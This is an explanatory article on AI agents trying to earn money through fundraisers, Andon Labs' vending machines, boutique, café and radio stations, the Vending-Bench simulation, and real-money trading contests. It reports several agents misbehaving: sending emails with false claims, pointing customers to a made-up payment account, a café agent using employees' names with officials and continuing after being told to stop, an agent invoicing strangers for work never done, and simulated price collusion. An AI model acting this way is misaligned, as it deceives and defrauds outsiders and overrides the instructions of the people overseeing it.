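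AI Digest's own rules probably contributed to this, though Tekofsky does not list them among her reasons. In late 2025, Claude agents tried to send around 300 emails, most of them containing false claims, such as partnerships with charities that did not exist. Most went to invented addresses, but dozens arrived. The programmer Simon Willison describes how angry one man was to receive an unrequested thank-you note from the Village's Claude Opus 4.5. AI Digest afterwards told the agents not to write to strangers, and during the 2026 fundraiser it introduced a form they had to use to request permission. Binksmith says that staff approve a message only if it offers the recipient substantial value, and that agents need no permission to contact other AIs. The agents therefore needed approval before writing to people who could donate.

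### Was capability the limit?

One reading of the 2026 result is that the agents were limited by how few people cared about the campaign, and no longer by their own capability. They could build a website, make a video and keep a campaign going for three weeks, but they raised about a quarter of what their less capable predecessors had.

The course of the campaign gives this some support. For the first 12 days the agents thought they were already ahead of the 2025 total, because they had found only a page showing $232 and took that for all of it. AI Digest then corrected them, and a member of staff told them to be more creative. According to the timeline, they had $300 at that point and raised another $210 in the remaining ten days or so. Donations came in no faster with a harder target, new videos and new games, averaging about $21 a day compared with $25 before.

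The other reading is that the two fundraisers had too little in common for a comparison.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Length | 38 days | about three weeks |
| Viewers in the chat | yes | no |
| Writing to strangers | no permission needed | permission needed |
| Charity | Helen Keller International, Malaria Consortium | Doctors Without Borders |
| First of its kind | yes | no |

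Any one of these differences might account for much of the gap, and the sums are so small that a single generous viewer could have closed it. Joel Becker, who has given money to the project, remarks in the comments on AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village* that "the effective sample size is tiny". Tekofsky compares the Village to anthropology rather than to a laboratory, since nobody can hold the first AI fundraiser twice. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues including Tekofsky, argues for long, messy tests in the real world because benchmarks can both overstate and understate what agents can do. Such tests can show that an agent is able to run a campaign, or that it will write 187,270 comments addressed to no one in particular, but they are a poor way to measure how much models improve from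 one year to the next.

The second reading is stronger. The 2026 run suggests that the agents could by then produce campaign material, but they were bad at finding an audience, which is also part of a fundraiser's job. GPT-5.4 assumed that it could not open a YouTube channel until a viewer known as Minuteandone told it to try. The same viewer reported broken links and suggested making a game. A better fundraiser would have thought of these things, and would have left ClawPrint after the first hundred comments or so. To separate skill from novelty, AI Digest would have to run old and new models side by side under the same rules, and have them sell to people who had never heard of the Village.

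Whichever reading is right, none of the three episodes came close to covering its costs. In its June 2025 funding appeal, AI Digest budgeted $50,000 a year for model calls across the Village and other demonstrations. That works out at about $5,200 for the 38 days of the first fundraiser and $2,700 for the T-shirt contest. Even if half of that went to other projects, both episodes cost more than they brought in, and the contest cost at least five times what it brought in. By June 2026 the Village cost around $10,000 a month for more than 15 agents. Four agents' share for three weeks would be roughly $2,000, and probably more, since these were among the newest models. AI Digest did not charge the agents for any of this, or for the hours its staff spent fixing computers and reading requests. In Qu and colleagues' scheme, these are level 1 agents, which run for as long as a sponsor pays.

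Donations are also weaker evidence of earning power than sales, because the agents don't have to give donors anything worth the money, and donors may have planned to give to a malaria charity anyway. The T-shirt contest is a better test because customers paid for goods, but many of them were already fans of the agents.

An agent that wants to build up capital will now find it harder to attract buyers than to open a shop. Anyone can open a print-on-demand shop for free in an afternoon, so many people have, and agents that can design shirts all day will add more. To attract buyers, an agent can pay for advertising, which takes seed capital, or build a following slowly while its running costs mount up. It can also rely on people's curiosity about it, as the Village's agents largely did, but that works best for the first agent to do it.

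Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had proposed the idea for the Village, announced a $100,000 gift to AI Digest to support the project. The agents had no control over this money, which was about 40 times what they raised in their two fundraisers combined.

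## Project Vend and the businesses of Andon Labs

Since 2025, the San Francisco startup Andon Labs has put AI agents in charge of office vending machines, a boutique, a café and four radio stations. Unlike the T-shirt sellers of AI Village, most of these agents had money to spend and people to do physical work. The vending business that Andon Labs ran with Anthropic lost money at first but made steady weekly profits from October 2025. The boutique was down $62,000 after about four months. Reports on the café and the radio stations mention sales but no profit.

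The founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, say they want to learn where agents fail and use the results to build better tests. In Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Petersson says failures are fine because they show how far away full automation is. They therefore have a reason to keep paying for a business that an ordinary owner might close.

### Phase one: selling below cost

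In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It had these tools:

- web search, for finding products and suppliers
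- email, for ordering goods and requesting physical help
- notes, for keeping balances and cash-flow forecasts
- the office messaging system Slack, for talking to customers
- control over the prices at the checkout

Claudius's email tool could not send messages outside the experiment. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, and Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves, so Claudius never had to persuade a real supplier to do business with it.

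The shop still lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15 per six cans, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. Customers paid through the payment app Venmo, but for a time Claudius told them to send the money to an account it had made up. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too. Claudius bought a large number of cubes, quoted prices without looking up its costs, and sold the cubes for less than it had paid. Anthropic attributes the steepest fall in the shop's value to this purchase.

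Claudius also charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. On 1 April 2025 it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

Better software can prevent some of these errors. A stock system that displays the purchase price makes it harder to sell a cube at a loss. The invented Venmo account is more worrying for an agent meant to manage its own money, because a customer who sends a payment there may pay a stranger. Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be helpful had made it too willing to grant requests, and most of the customers were Anthropic employees who enjoyed testing it.

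Other models had similar trouble. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven vending machines at AI companies and related firms, with total sales of over $14,000. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. In the same promotion, it agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It eventually calculated that it had promised about $493,000 of goods for $40 of revenue, asked Andon Labs for advice, and cancelled the orders. If the customers had been serious and the agent had had nobody to ask, the business would have gone bankrupt.

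### Phase two: records and procedures

Anthropic's second report on *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a better-run business. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the old model. Claudius received a customer database, an inventory system that showed what it had paid for each item, a web browser, and a tool for collecting payment before ordering. A second agent, Clothius, designed T-shirts, hats and stress balls, and a third, Seymour Cash, became chief executive. The business expanded to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London.

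Anthropic's chart of weekly profits for all locations combined runs from March to December 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes heavy losses in April and May and a profit in every week from October. Anthropic is a little more cautious, writing that weeks with a loss had largely disappeared but that the business could not yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

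Anthropic credits procedures with much of the improvement. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius now had to research the price and delivery time before answering. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the quotes were realistic. This explanation is plausible, since the worst losses in phase one came from quoting without checking. However, Anthropic changed many things at once and did not test them separately. Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September 2025, just before the unbroken run of profits, so the newer model may explain more of the improvement. Customers had also grown tired of haggling.

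The chief executive, Seymour Cash, probably did not help. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and Seymour Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for each one it refused. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. Some nights the two agents wrote to each other for hours about "eternal transcendence". In one message, Seymour Cash reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a $15,000 quarterly target and miscalculated the remaining amount by about $64.

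People still did a lot of the work. Anthropic withheld a payment interface so that Claudius had to check with a person before each purchase. An employee stopped the agents from signing a contract to buy onions in the future at a fixed price, which a 1958 US law prohibits. Another told Claudius that it had no authority to hire a security guard, and that its offer of $10 an hour was below California's minimum wage. Some tungsten cubes became profitable after Andon Labs bought a laser engraving machine. Anthropic does not give a total profit or mention model calls, staff time or rent among the costs, so the profitable weeks do not show that Claudius funded itself.

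### A boutique with a $7,500 rent

Andon Market opened in April 2026 in Cow Hollow, an affluent part of San Francisco. Petersson and Backlund signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave the agent, Luna, $100,000 and a corporate card. Luna initially ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Libertatea's *Un agent AI a primit 100.000 de dolari*, a Romanian article. Luna designed the shop and stocked it with candles, books, snacks, games and a $75 hoodie.

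The rent comes to $270,000 over three years, nearly three times Luna's seed capital. The landlord presumably relied on Andon Labs to cover the rest. Petersson acknowledges that people signed the lease and helped with permits, which Luna sometimes struggled with.

KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported in April that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely. The earliest published result, a loss of about $13,000, appears in *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of the reporting behind Bloomberg Law's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Luna calculated that the shop had to take in about $500 a day to break even.

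That estimate looks low if it refers to sales. Rent is about $250 a day. Luna had also hired two full-time workers, who would cost another $229 a day, averaged over the week, at an assumed $20 an hour. That leaves $21 a day for goods, electricity and everything else.

In the latest known result, Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* cites a New York Times report that the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months. If that figure includes rent, the lease accounts for $30,000 of it. Part of the rest probably went to furnishing the shop and buying the first stock, so the shop may lose less in an ordinary month than the average of $15,500. At that average rate, the remaining $38,000 would last about two and a half months.

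Luna was also a lenient manager. Employees arrived late 27 times, and Luna replied with some version of "no worries". It approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. When a worker asked for a small advance on her pay, Luna offered to send it by Venmo, although it had no Venmo account. In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written.

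The loss is weak evidence of what an agent could earn under pressure to make money, because the shop faced little such pressure. Felix Johnson, who leads the shop's staff, told Axios in *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* that they were not pushing sales and that the shop's rent and operations were paid for three years. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop except to advertise Andon Labs. If he is right, the company may consider $62,000 a fair price for the publicity, but the value of that publicity does not appear in Luna's account.

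The publicity brought in customers, much as it had for AI Village. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post from the shop's thirteenth day, Luna acknowledged that some people came out of curiosity about the AI and that this would not sustain the shop through a three-year lease.

### The café whose business "boomed"

Andon Labs also signed a lease in Stockholm and gave Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini, the café there to run. The café opened in mid-April 2026. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* bases its headline on revenue of 44,000 kronor (about $4,659) in the first two weeks. Mona sold one customer 300 free-coffee vouchers for $952 and charged a startup $317 to name a pastry after it for three months. If both payments fell within the two weeks, they made up more than a quarter of the revenue.

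The article gives no profit figure, so "boomed" overstates the café's results. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reported in May that the café had sold more than $5,700 of food and drink but had less than $5,000 of its budget left. The website Whatschat puts the original budget at over $21,000, so the café had used up more than $16,000 within weeks of opening. Whatschat attributes much of the spending to one-time setup costs, but two weeks of sales are too few to tell whether the café could pay its baristas and rent.

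Mona added to the costs by ordering badly. It missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to buy emergency supplies from a grocery delivery service. It placed ten orders with another supplier in 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees. It bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas put its stranger purchases, including 6,000 napkins, on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

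The café was also a small test of identity rules. Swedes commonly prove their identity online with BankID, but the police website where Mona applied for an outdoor seating permit did not require it. Mona enclosed a drawing of the street, which it had never seen, and the police sent the application back for revision. When Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing department, it used an Andon Labs employee's name because it expected officials to answer a person sooner. The company told it to stop, but it then used another employee's name.

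Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, objects that the police and suppliers never agreed to spend their time on the experiment, and argues that a person should check any action that affects outsiders. The café's results also leave out this unpaid work, such as the time a supplier spends sorting out Mona's emails headed "EMERGENCY".

### Radio stations and other online businesses

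The radio stations needed no premises or stock. Andon Labs gave four agents $20 each and told them to develop a personality, make money and assume that the broadcast would never end. According to Android Authority, the models were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* reports that the agents chose the music, managed the finances and had to find their own sponsors.

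The four radio stations earned a few hundred dollars between them in about six months. Barrett Media (2026) reports that Gemini found the only real sponsor, for $45, while Claude spent its budget on protest songs and tried to resign on air. Four stations broadcasting continuously for six months produce roughly 17,500 hours of radio, so if the total was $350, they averaged 2 cents per broadcast hour. Qu and colleagues cited a running cost of about a dollar an hour for one cheap model. A radio agent can make fewer model calls while a song is playing, but it would have to make very few to cover its costs on 2 cents an hour.

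The stations had no physical product, but this did not make them profitable. Like the agents of AI Village, they had trouble finding anyone willing to pay.

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which appeared by early December 2026, agents running on newer models devised and launched 15 businesses with their own websites, and all 15 lost money. The businesses included calls from Santa, translations and same-day funeral programmes.

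| Developer of the model | Businesses | Sales | Combined loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 | 0 | $447 | $89 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 11 | $1,013 | $203 |
| Google | 5 | 1 | $1,282 | $256 |

SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026), a machine-written summary, reports that each business had $1,000 of seed capital and 77 hours, and identifies the OpenAI and Anthropic models as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The OpenAI agents came first because they spent the least, and they would have finished with more money if they had done nothing. Most human founders would also show a loss after three days, so the result is weak evidence of what these businesses might earn in a year.

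Some agents in a similar trial did sleep for most of it. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026) described seven models that each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They made nothing. One agent, running on Qwen 3.8, invoiced strangers for $12,431 of work it had not done, and the researchers voided the invoices. Model calls cost about $2,800, an average of $400 per agent, which was more than the $300 each agent started with.

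### Simulated profits in Vending-Bench

Agents do much better in Vending-Bench, the simulation that Andon Labs built before it worked with real machines. In the current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs one vending machine for a simulated year. It looks for suppliers, negotiates by email, moves goods from storage to the machine and sets prices. How much simulated customers buy depends on the price, weather, season and day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

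The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs made this version harder after its experience with real machines. Suppliers may now overcharge or go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182, Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937 and GPT-5.6 Sol with $9,619. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, four times Astra's result. The best score had been rising by about $822 a month. If it kept rising at that rate, it would take almost five more years to reach $63,000.

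The score leaves out the cost of model calls. Andon Labs reports that a run produces 60 to 100 million output tokens, the word fragments that models write. At an assumed $20 per million, the output would cost $1,200 to $2,000, not counting the cost of the text the model reads. After these costs, Astra would still have a large surplus, but a weaker model that ended the year with $1,500 might not.

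The next table sets Astra's simulated result beside those of the real ventures. Project Vend is missing because Anthropic has not published a total.

| Business | Seed capital | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated vending machine (GPT-6 Astra) | $500 | one year | $15,515 in the bank |
| Andon Market | $100,000 | about four months | $62,000 loss |
| Stockholm café | over $21,000 | opening to May 2026 | under $5,000 left |
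| Four radio stations | $80 | about six months | a few hundred dollars of revenue |
| 15 online businesses | $15,000 | 77 hours | $2,742 loss |

The simulation may still be useful despite the gap. A vending machine that costs $2 a day is a much easier business than a boutique that costs $250 a day before wages. Luna and Mona also started on weaker models than those now at the top of the ranking. Project Vend is the fairest comparison because it was the same kind of business, and its real agent eventually made money on its sales.

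But Vending-Bench, like *CoffeeBench*, gives the agent a ready-made business, including a location, a bank account and passers-by who want a drink. No customer tries to persuade the agent to sell something for far less than it is worth. Agents compete only in a separate version, in which several run machines on the same street. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it.

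### Hired workers and their legal employer

Luna and Mona seem to counter the sceptics' claim that software without hands can do little in the physical world, because an agent can pay people to act for it. Fortune (2026) reports that the café's agent advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers without help. Petersson describes the arrangement as having no human decision-makers, although people still do the physical tasks.

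The following table shows who supplied the rest.

| Venture | Premises | Money | Employer | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Anthropic's offices | People approved purchases; the Venmo account's holder is not public | Claudius had no employees | Andon Labs staff and helpers in New York and London |
| Andon Market | Andon Labs signed the lease | Andon Labs provided the account and card | Andon Labs | Shop staff and hired painters |
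| Stockholm café | Andon Labs signed the lease | Andon Labs provided the budget; the account's holder is not public | Andon Labs | Baristas |
| Radio stations | None | Andon Labs provided $20 each; the accounts' holder is not public | No employees | None |

Andon Labs formally employs everyone at the shop and the café and guarantees their pay. If Luna cancels a shift, people at the company sort out the worker's wages. If the worker Luna dismissed brought a claim over the dismissal, Andon Labs would have to answer it as the legal employer. An agent on its own could not offer workers this protection. Luna did not mention AI in its job advertisements because it thought that doing so would deter good candidates. Those candidates would presumably be even warier of an employer that did not legally exist.

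The painters better support the view that an agent does not need a body. Luna found them on Yelp, a review site, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review. It was a one-off job that required no employment contract. An agent with its own money could buy such work this way if the worker accepted its form of payment and did not care who the customer was.

An agent can pay someone to do a single task more easily than it can employ them. That might be enough to have a parcel collected or a computer plugged in, but a shop or café needs daily staff, a lease, permits and someone the tax office can hold responsible. A company without human members could perhaps take on that responsibility, if the law allowed an agent to set one up.

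Hiring workers also raises the amount an agent has to earn. At the assumed wage of $20 an hour, Luna's first two employees would cost about $83,000 a year, more than five times what the best model has after a year of selling drinks in a simulation. The employees also did some of the managing. Kaia Rivera, who opens the shop each morning, told The New York Times that she has to "boss the boss" because Luna forgets things.

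## Trading with real money: Alpha Arena

Alpha Arena is a contest in which language models trade in financial markets with real money. Nof1, a company that studies AI in markets, ran the first season on a cryptocurrency exchange from mid-October to 3 November 2025 and gave each of six models $10,000. Two made a profit, but the six together lost more than a quarter of the money. In later contests on American shares and prediction markets, most models lost money too.

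Difficulty finding customers held back most of the agents in the shops and fundraisers. A trader doesn't have to find them, because an exchange matches each order with whoever offers the best price. Trading also needs no stock, staff or lease. But it needs seed capital, and the people and programs on the other side of each trade are trying to make money too.

### How the models traded

The first season had two Chinese models, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.1, and four American ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All six traded on Hyperliquid, an exchange that records its trades on a blockchain. They could trade perpetual futures on bitcoin and five other cryptocurrencies. These are contracts that follow an asset's price and never expire, and they let a trader bet on a rise or a fall without owning the asset. The models could also use leverage, which means taking a position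 larger than the money put down for it and increases both gains and losses.

Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the procedure. Every two or three minutes, the company's software sent each model recent prices, trading volumes, standard technical indicators and the state of its account. The models received no news and no history of their earlier decisions. Each could buy, bet on a fall, hold or close a position, and it chose the size and leverage. It also had to give a reason, a confidence score and an exit plan.

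On 19 October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026 with 20 times leverage. The position was worth about $67,000, of which Claude put down about $3,350. Claude planned to sell at $111,000, or at $106,361 if the price fell. It reviewed the position 443 times over almost 16 hours and kept it each time, until the price reached the $111,000 target. The price had risen 2.8%, and Claude gained about $1,840 before fees, or 55% of the money it put down. If the price had dropped 3.8% without triggering the planned sale, the exchange would have closed the position and Claude would have lost about $2,500.

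Nof1 supplied the capital and the data, and its software placed the orders, so no model needed an account or a key. The company also spent weeks adjusting the instructions. In early trials, the models made so many trades for tiny gains that fees determined most of the result. In response, Nof1 required exit plans, encouraged fewer and larger positions, and introduced leverage.

Several models also read a list of prices in the wrong order, even though the instructions stated the order. In one trial, Nof1 allowed no more than three "hold" decisions in a row. After the third, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a new plan and immediately went back to holding. An agent trading alone would have to discover such faults in itself, probably through trading losses.

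### Two winners in the first season

Press reports agree on the final balances of the two winners but not on those of the four losers. The first column is calculated from the profits and losses in Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto*, and the second comes from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

| Model | Benzinga | ForkLog |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,232 | $12,231 |
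| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | $4,126 |
| All six | $43,171 | $42,298 |

The group therefore lost 28% or 30%. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* also puts GPT-5's loss at 63%, which supports the first column. GPT-5 would have needed a 168% gain to get from $3,733 back to $10,000.

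Early standings were a poor guide to the final ones. DeepSeek was up 40% after two days, according to CCN's *Best AI for Crypto Profits?* (2025), but finished up 5%. Claude's account was above $12,000 shortly before its bitcoin trade closed, but by the end Claude had lost at least 30% of its stake.

### Four contests on American shares

For season 1.5, which ran for two weeks in November and December 2025, Nof1 changed the market and the information the models received. Eight models traded US technology shares in four parallel contests, with $10,000 per model in each. Nof1 gave the models a wider range of signals in one contest, told them to trade defensively in another, showed them how their rivals were doing in a third, and called for high leverage in the fourth.

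Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports that the whole portfolio lost about a third of its value and only six of the 32 results were profitable. Grok 4.20 had four of the six. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* (2025) quotes Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, as saying that Grok made money in every contest and gained 12% on average. The other seven models must then have lost about 40% of their combined money.

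The number of trades again seems to have mattered. In the contest where the models could see their rivals' performance, Grok traded 158 times and Alibaba's Qwen traded 1,418 times. Qwen, whose earlier version had won season 1, did not finish in the top three. GPT-5.1 came second, although GPT-5 had come last a month earlier.

As of May 2026, Nof1 was preparing a second season in which the models could search the web, think for longer and take several steps before trading. BitcoinWorld's *AI Trading Lab Nof1 Secures $15M From Sui Group and Carthage* reports on the season's funding. Azhang says in Business Standard that language models "can’t really make money by themselves" and need elaborate software and data around them. His company sells such software to private traders, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but Nof1's trials support it.

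### Agents in prediction markets

A prediction market lets people trade contracts on future events. For example, a contract might pay $1 if New York is warmer than 50 degrees tomorrow and nothing otherwise. A price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60%. An agent that knows the true chance is 70% gains an average of 10 cents per contract it buys at that price, before other costs.

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, an American prediction market, for 57 days from 12 January 2026. For the last four weeks they also traded with real money on Polymarket, a competitor that uses cryptocurrency. The models could search the web and keep notes, and made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes.

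| Model | Kalshi trades | Kalshi return | Polymarket trades | Polymarket return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | −16.0% | 95 | −0.09% |
| Grok 4.20 | 424 | −20.0% | 18 | −1.85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | −20.5% | 127 | −0.42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | −25.9% | 86 | −2.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | −30.5% | 155 | −1.81% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | −30.8% | 0 | 0.00% |

None of the six made money on either market. Grok 4.20, which won season 1.5, was up 15.5% on Kalshi on 6 February after 17 days of correct predictions. On 11 February it lost 9% in a few hours when several related bets failed at once.

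Zhang and colleagues offered the models a fixed list of Kalshi markets, many of them on the weather, and weather bets made up 71% to 97% of each model's settled positions. The result may therefore reflect skill at forecasting temperatures more than skill at trading in general. Trading costs were high. The gap between the buying and selling price was often 2 to 5 cents, so a model that bought at 50 cents might be able to sell only at 48, an immediate loss of 4%. Often nobody was offering the other side of a trade. More web searching was not associated with better results.

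The losses on Polymarket were much smaller, possibly because the models could choose from all its markets or because they risked less money there. Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled bets and still lost money, which can happen when a trader pays 90 cents for each likely outcome and loses all of it when one fails.

Newer models did little better in a three-day trial with simulated money. On Kalshi, GPT-5.4 gained 1.2% on five trades, Claude Opus 4.6 was almost flat, and GLM-5 lost 4.1%. Simulated orders always find a buyer or seller, so these results look better than they would in real trading. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed past Kalshi markets for a much weaker model, GPT-4.1 nano, and likewise found that careless trading loses money to fees and failed bets. A simple rule-based strategy that accounted for fees could stay competitive when prices moved a lot.

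### Why a few weeks prove little

Traders commonly judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio S, the average yearly return above that of a safe investment divided by the volatility, which measures how much the return varies from year to year. If the average excess return is μ and the volatility is σ, then

S = μ / σ

After T years, chance alone moves the measured average by roughly σ/√T. The t-statistic compares the return with that margin of error:

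t = μ / (σ/√T) = S√T

Statisticians often want t to reach about 2 before they treat a result as more than luck. Suppose a strategy earns 20% a year above the safe rate with a volatility of 20%, so S = 1. After one year the margin of error is 20 percentage points, as large as the return. After four years it is 10 points, and t reaches 2.

| Trading record | Length | t if S = 1 | S needed for t = 2 |
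|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena season 1.5 | 14 days | 0.20 | 10.2 |
| Alpha Arena season 1 | 17 days | 0.22 | 9.3 |
| Prediction Arena | 57 days | 0.40 | 5.1 |
| Four years of trading | 4 years | 2.00 | 1.0 |

If returns follow a bell curve, a trader with an S of 1 would be ahead after 17 days about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a trader with no skill. Leverage doesn't widen this gap, because it multiplies the average return and the volatility equally. Checking prices every three minutes doesn't widen it either. A trader can demonstrate skill sooner by making many small, unrelated bets, but six cryptocurrencies that tend to rise and fall together offer few such bets.

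At least one contestant will also nearly always do well. If six traders with no skill each had an independent 50% chance of a profit, at least one would make money 98% of the time. Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, counted 11 public AI trading contests, according to Business Standard. Every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two.

The losses deserve a little more weight than the gains, because fees are a certain cost. It doesn't take four years of data to see that a model making 1,418 trades in two weeks has to earn a lot just to cover its fees. The contests are therefore better evidence that these models traded too much than that they could not predict prices.

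### Tests on longer records

Running a strategy on old prices easily gives a longer record, but a language model may have learned from its training data what happened next. For example, if a model is asked in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020, its training data already includes accounts of the crash. This lookahead bias makes historical tests too favourable.

Even so, models have done poorly. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, tested published strategies on two decades of prices for over 100 shares and found that most of their reported advantage disappeared. The strategies were too cautious in rising markets, where they did worse than simply holding the shares, and took too much risk in falling ones. *Quant-Arena* (October 2026) had nine recent models write trading strategies and ran the best from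 each on 2024 data. Five of those strategies lost between 3% and 12% over the year.

Strategies from other kinds of machine learning have a similar problem. *AlphaCrafter* (2026) reports that several did well on past data but much worse when they traded at live prices through a practice account at a real broker. Its own system, in which several agents work together, was more consistent.

Public results may also understate what agents can do. In *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, the former hedge fund data scientist Alexander Izydorczyk calls the results so far "indistinguishable from random". But he expects anyone who finds a working strategy to keep it secret, since competitors would copy it. This is plausible, so the lack of public successes is only weak evidence that there are no private ones.

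### Small capital, small profits

Even a very good trader earns little on $10,000. A return of 20% a year is $2,000, or about $5.50 a day before running costs. The logo-selling agent in the freelance example would make almost as much from one job a week, with hardly any capital.

The cost of running the agent can exceed that amount. Claude reviewed its bitcoin position about every two minutes, or around 676 model calls a day. If each call cost one cent, the agent would spend $6.76 a day and lose money despite its 20% return. It could make fewer calls, since a strategy that holds positions for days or weeks hardly needs a decision every two minutes.

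With $1 million, the same return would bring in almost $550 a day for the same number of calls. Trading is therefore a good way to grow existing capital but a poor way to earn initial capital. At 20% a year, with all profits reinvested and no running costs, $10,000 takes more than 12 years to become $100,000. An agent with no money can't trade, and one that starts with $100 makes $20 in its first year.

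GPT-5's 63% loss illustrates the danger of leverage. Even a trader with a real advantage can lose everything by betting too much at once.

### Competition and limits on size

A successful trader's gains come from someone else's losses. An article from the broker Interactive Brokers recommends asking who is losing on the other side of any trade and why they will keep doing so. It says that profits come from constraints on other traders, such as rules that prohibit a fund from holding certain assets, or trades that are too small or awkward to be worth the fund's time. A language model that reads the same price chart as everyone else has no such advantage.

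In popular markets, an agent competes with professional firms that have private research, lower trading costs and programs that react in a fraction of a second. Moran thinks an agent from one of the contests would do better inside a top hedge fund. It may well, but the fund would own the money and keep the profit.

Agents can also worsen each other's trades. Changpeng Zhao, former head of the exchange Binance, warns in CCN's report that traders who share a strategy buy and sell at the same time. If thousands of people use the same model with similar instructions, the later orders get a worse price.

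Small markets are more promising because large firms have little reason to enter them, but these markets can't absorb much money. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) gives the total trading volume of three Polymarket markets on American economic data: $69,472 for January 2026 inflation, $308,214 for March unemployment, and $455,385 for growth in late 2025. An agent that accounted for a tenth of all trading in the inflation market and made 5 cents on each dollar it traded would earn about $350. If it tried to trade much more, its own orders would push the price against it.

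An agent could perhaps cover its running costs with many such small profits. A few hundred dollars a month is too little to interest a hedge fund but would pay for a modest server and a sensible number of model calls. The agent would still have to keep finding new markets, and other agents that are cheap to run would be looking for the same ones.

### Trading through someone else's account

Regulated American brokers collect a customer's name, date of birth, address and an identification number, such as a Social Security number, for their KYC checks, but an agent has only a name. Kalshi also checks identity, so a person or company must have opened the accounts in *Prediction Arena*. The models there could trade but not move funds elsewhere.

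Some brokers now let agents trade for an existing customer. Robinhood, an American broker popular with private investors, introduced such a service on 27 May 2026. The customer opens a separate account, puts money in it and connects an agent. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that the agent can spend only the money in that account. According to The Decoder, the agent can also read the customer's balances, positions and order history. The Decoder adds that the customer is notified of every trade and can disconnect the agent at any time.

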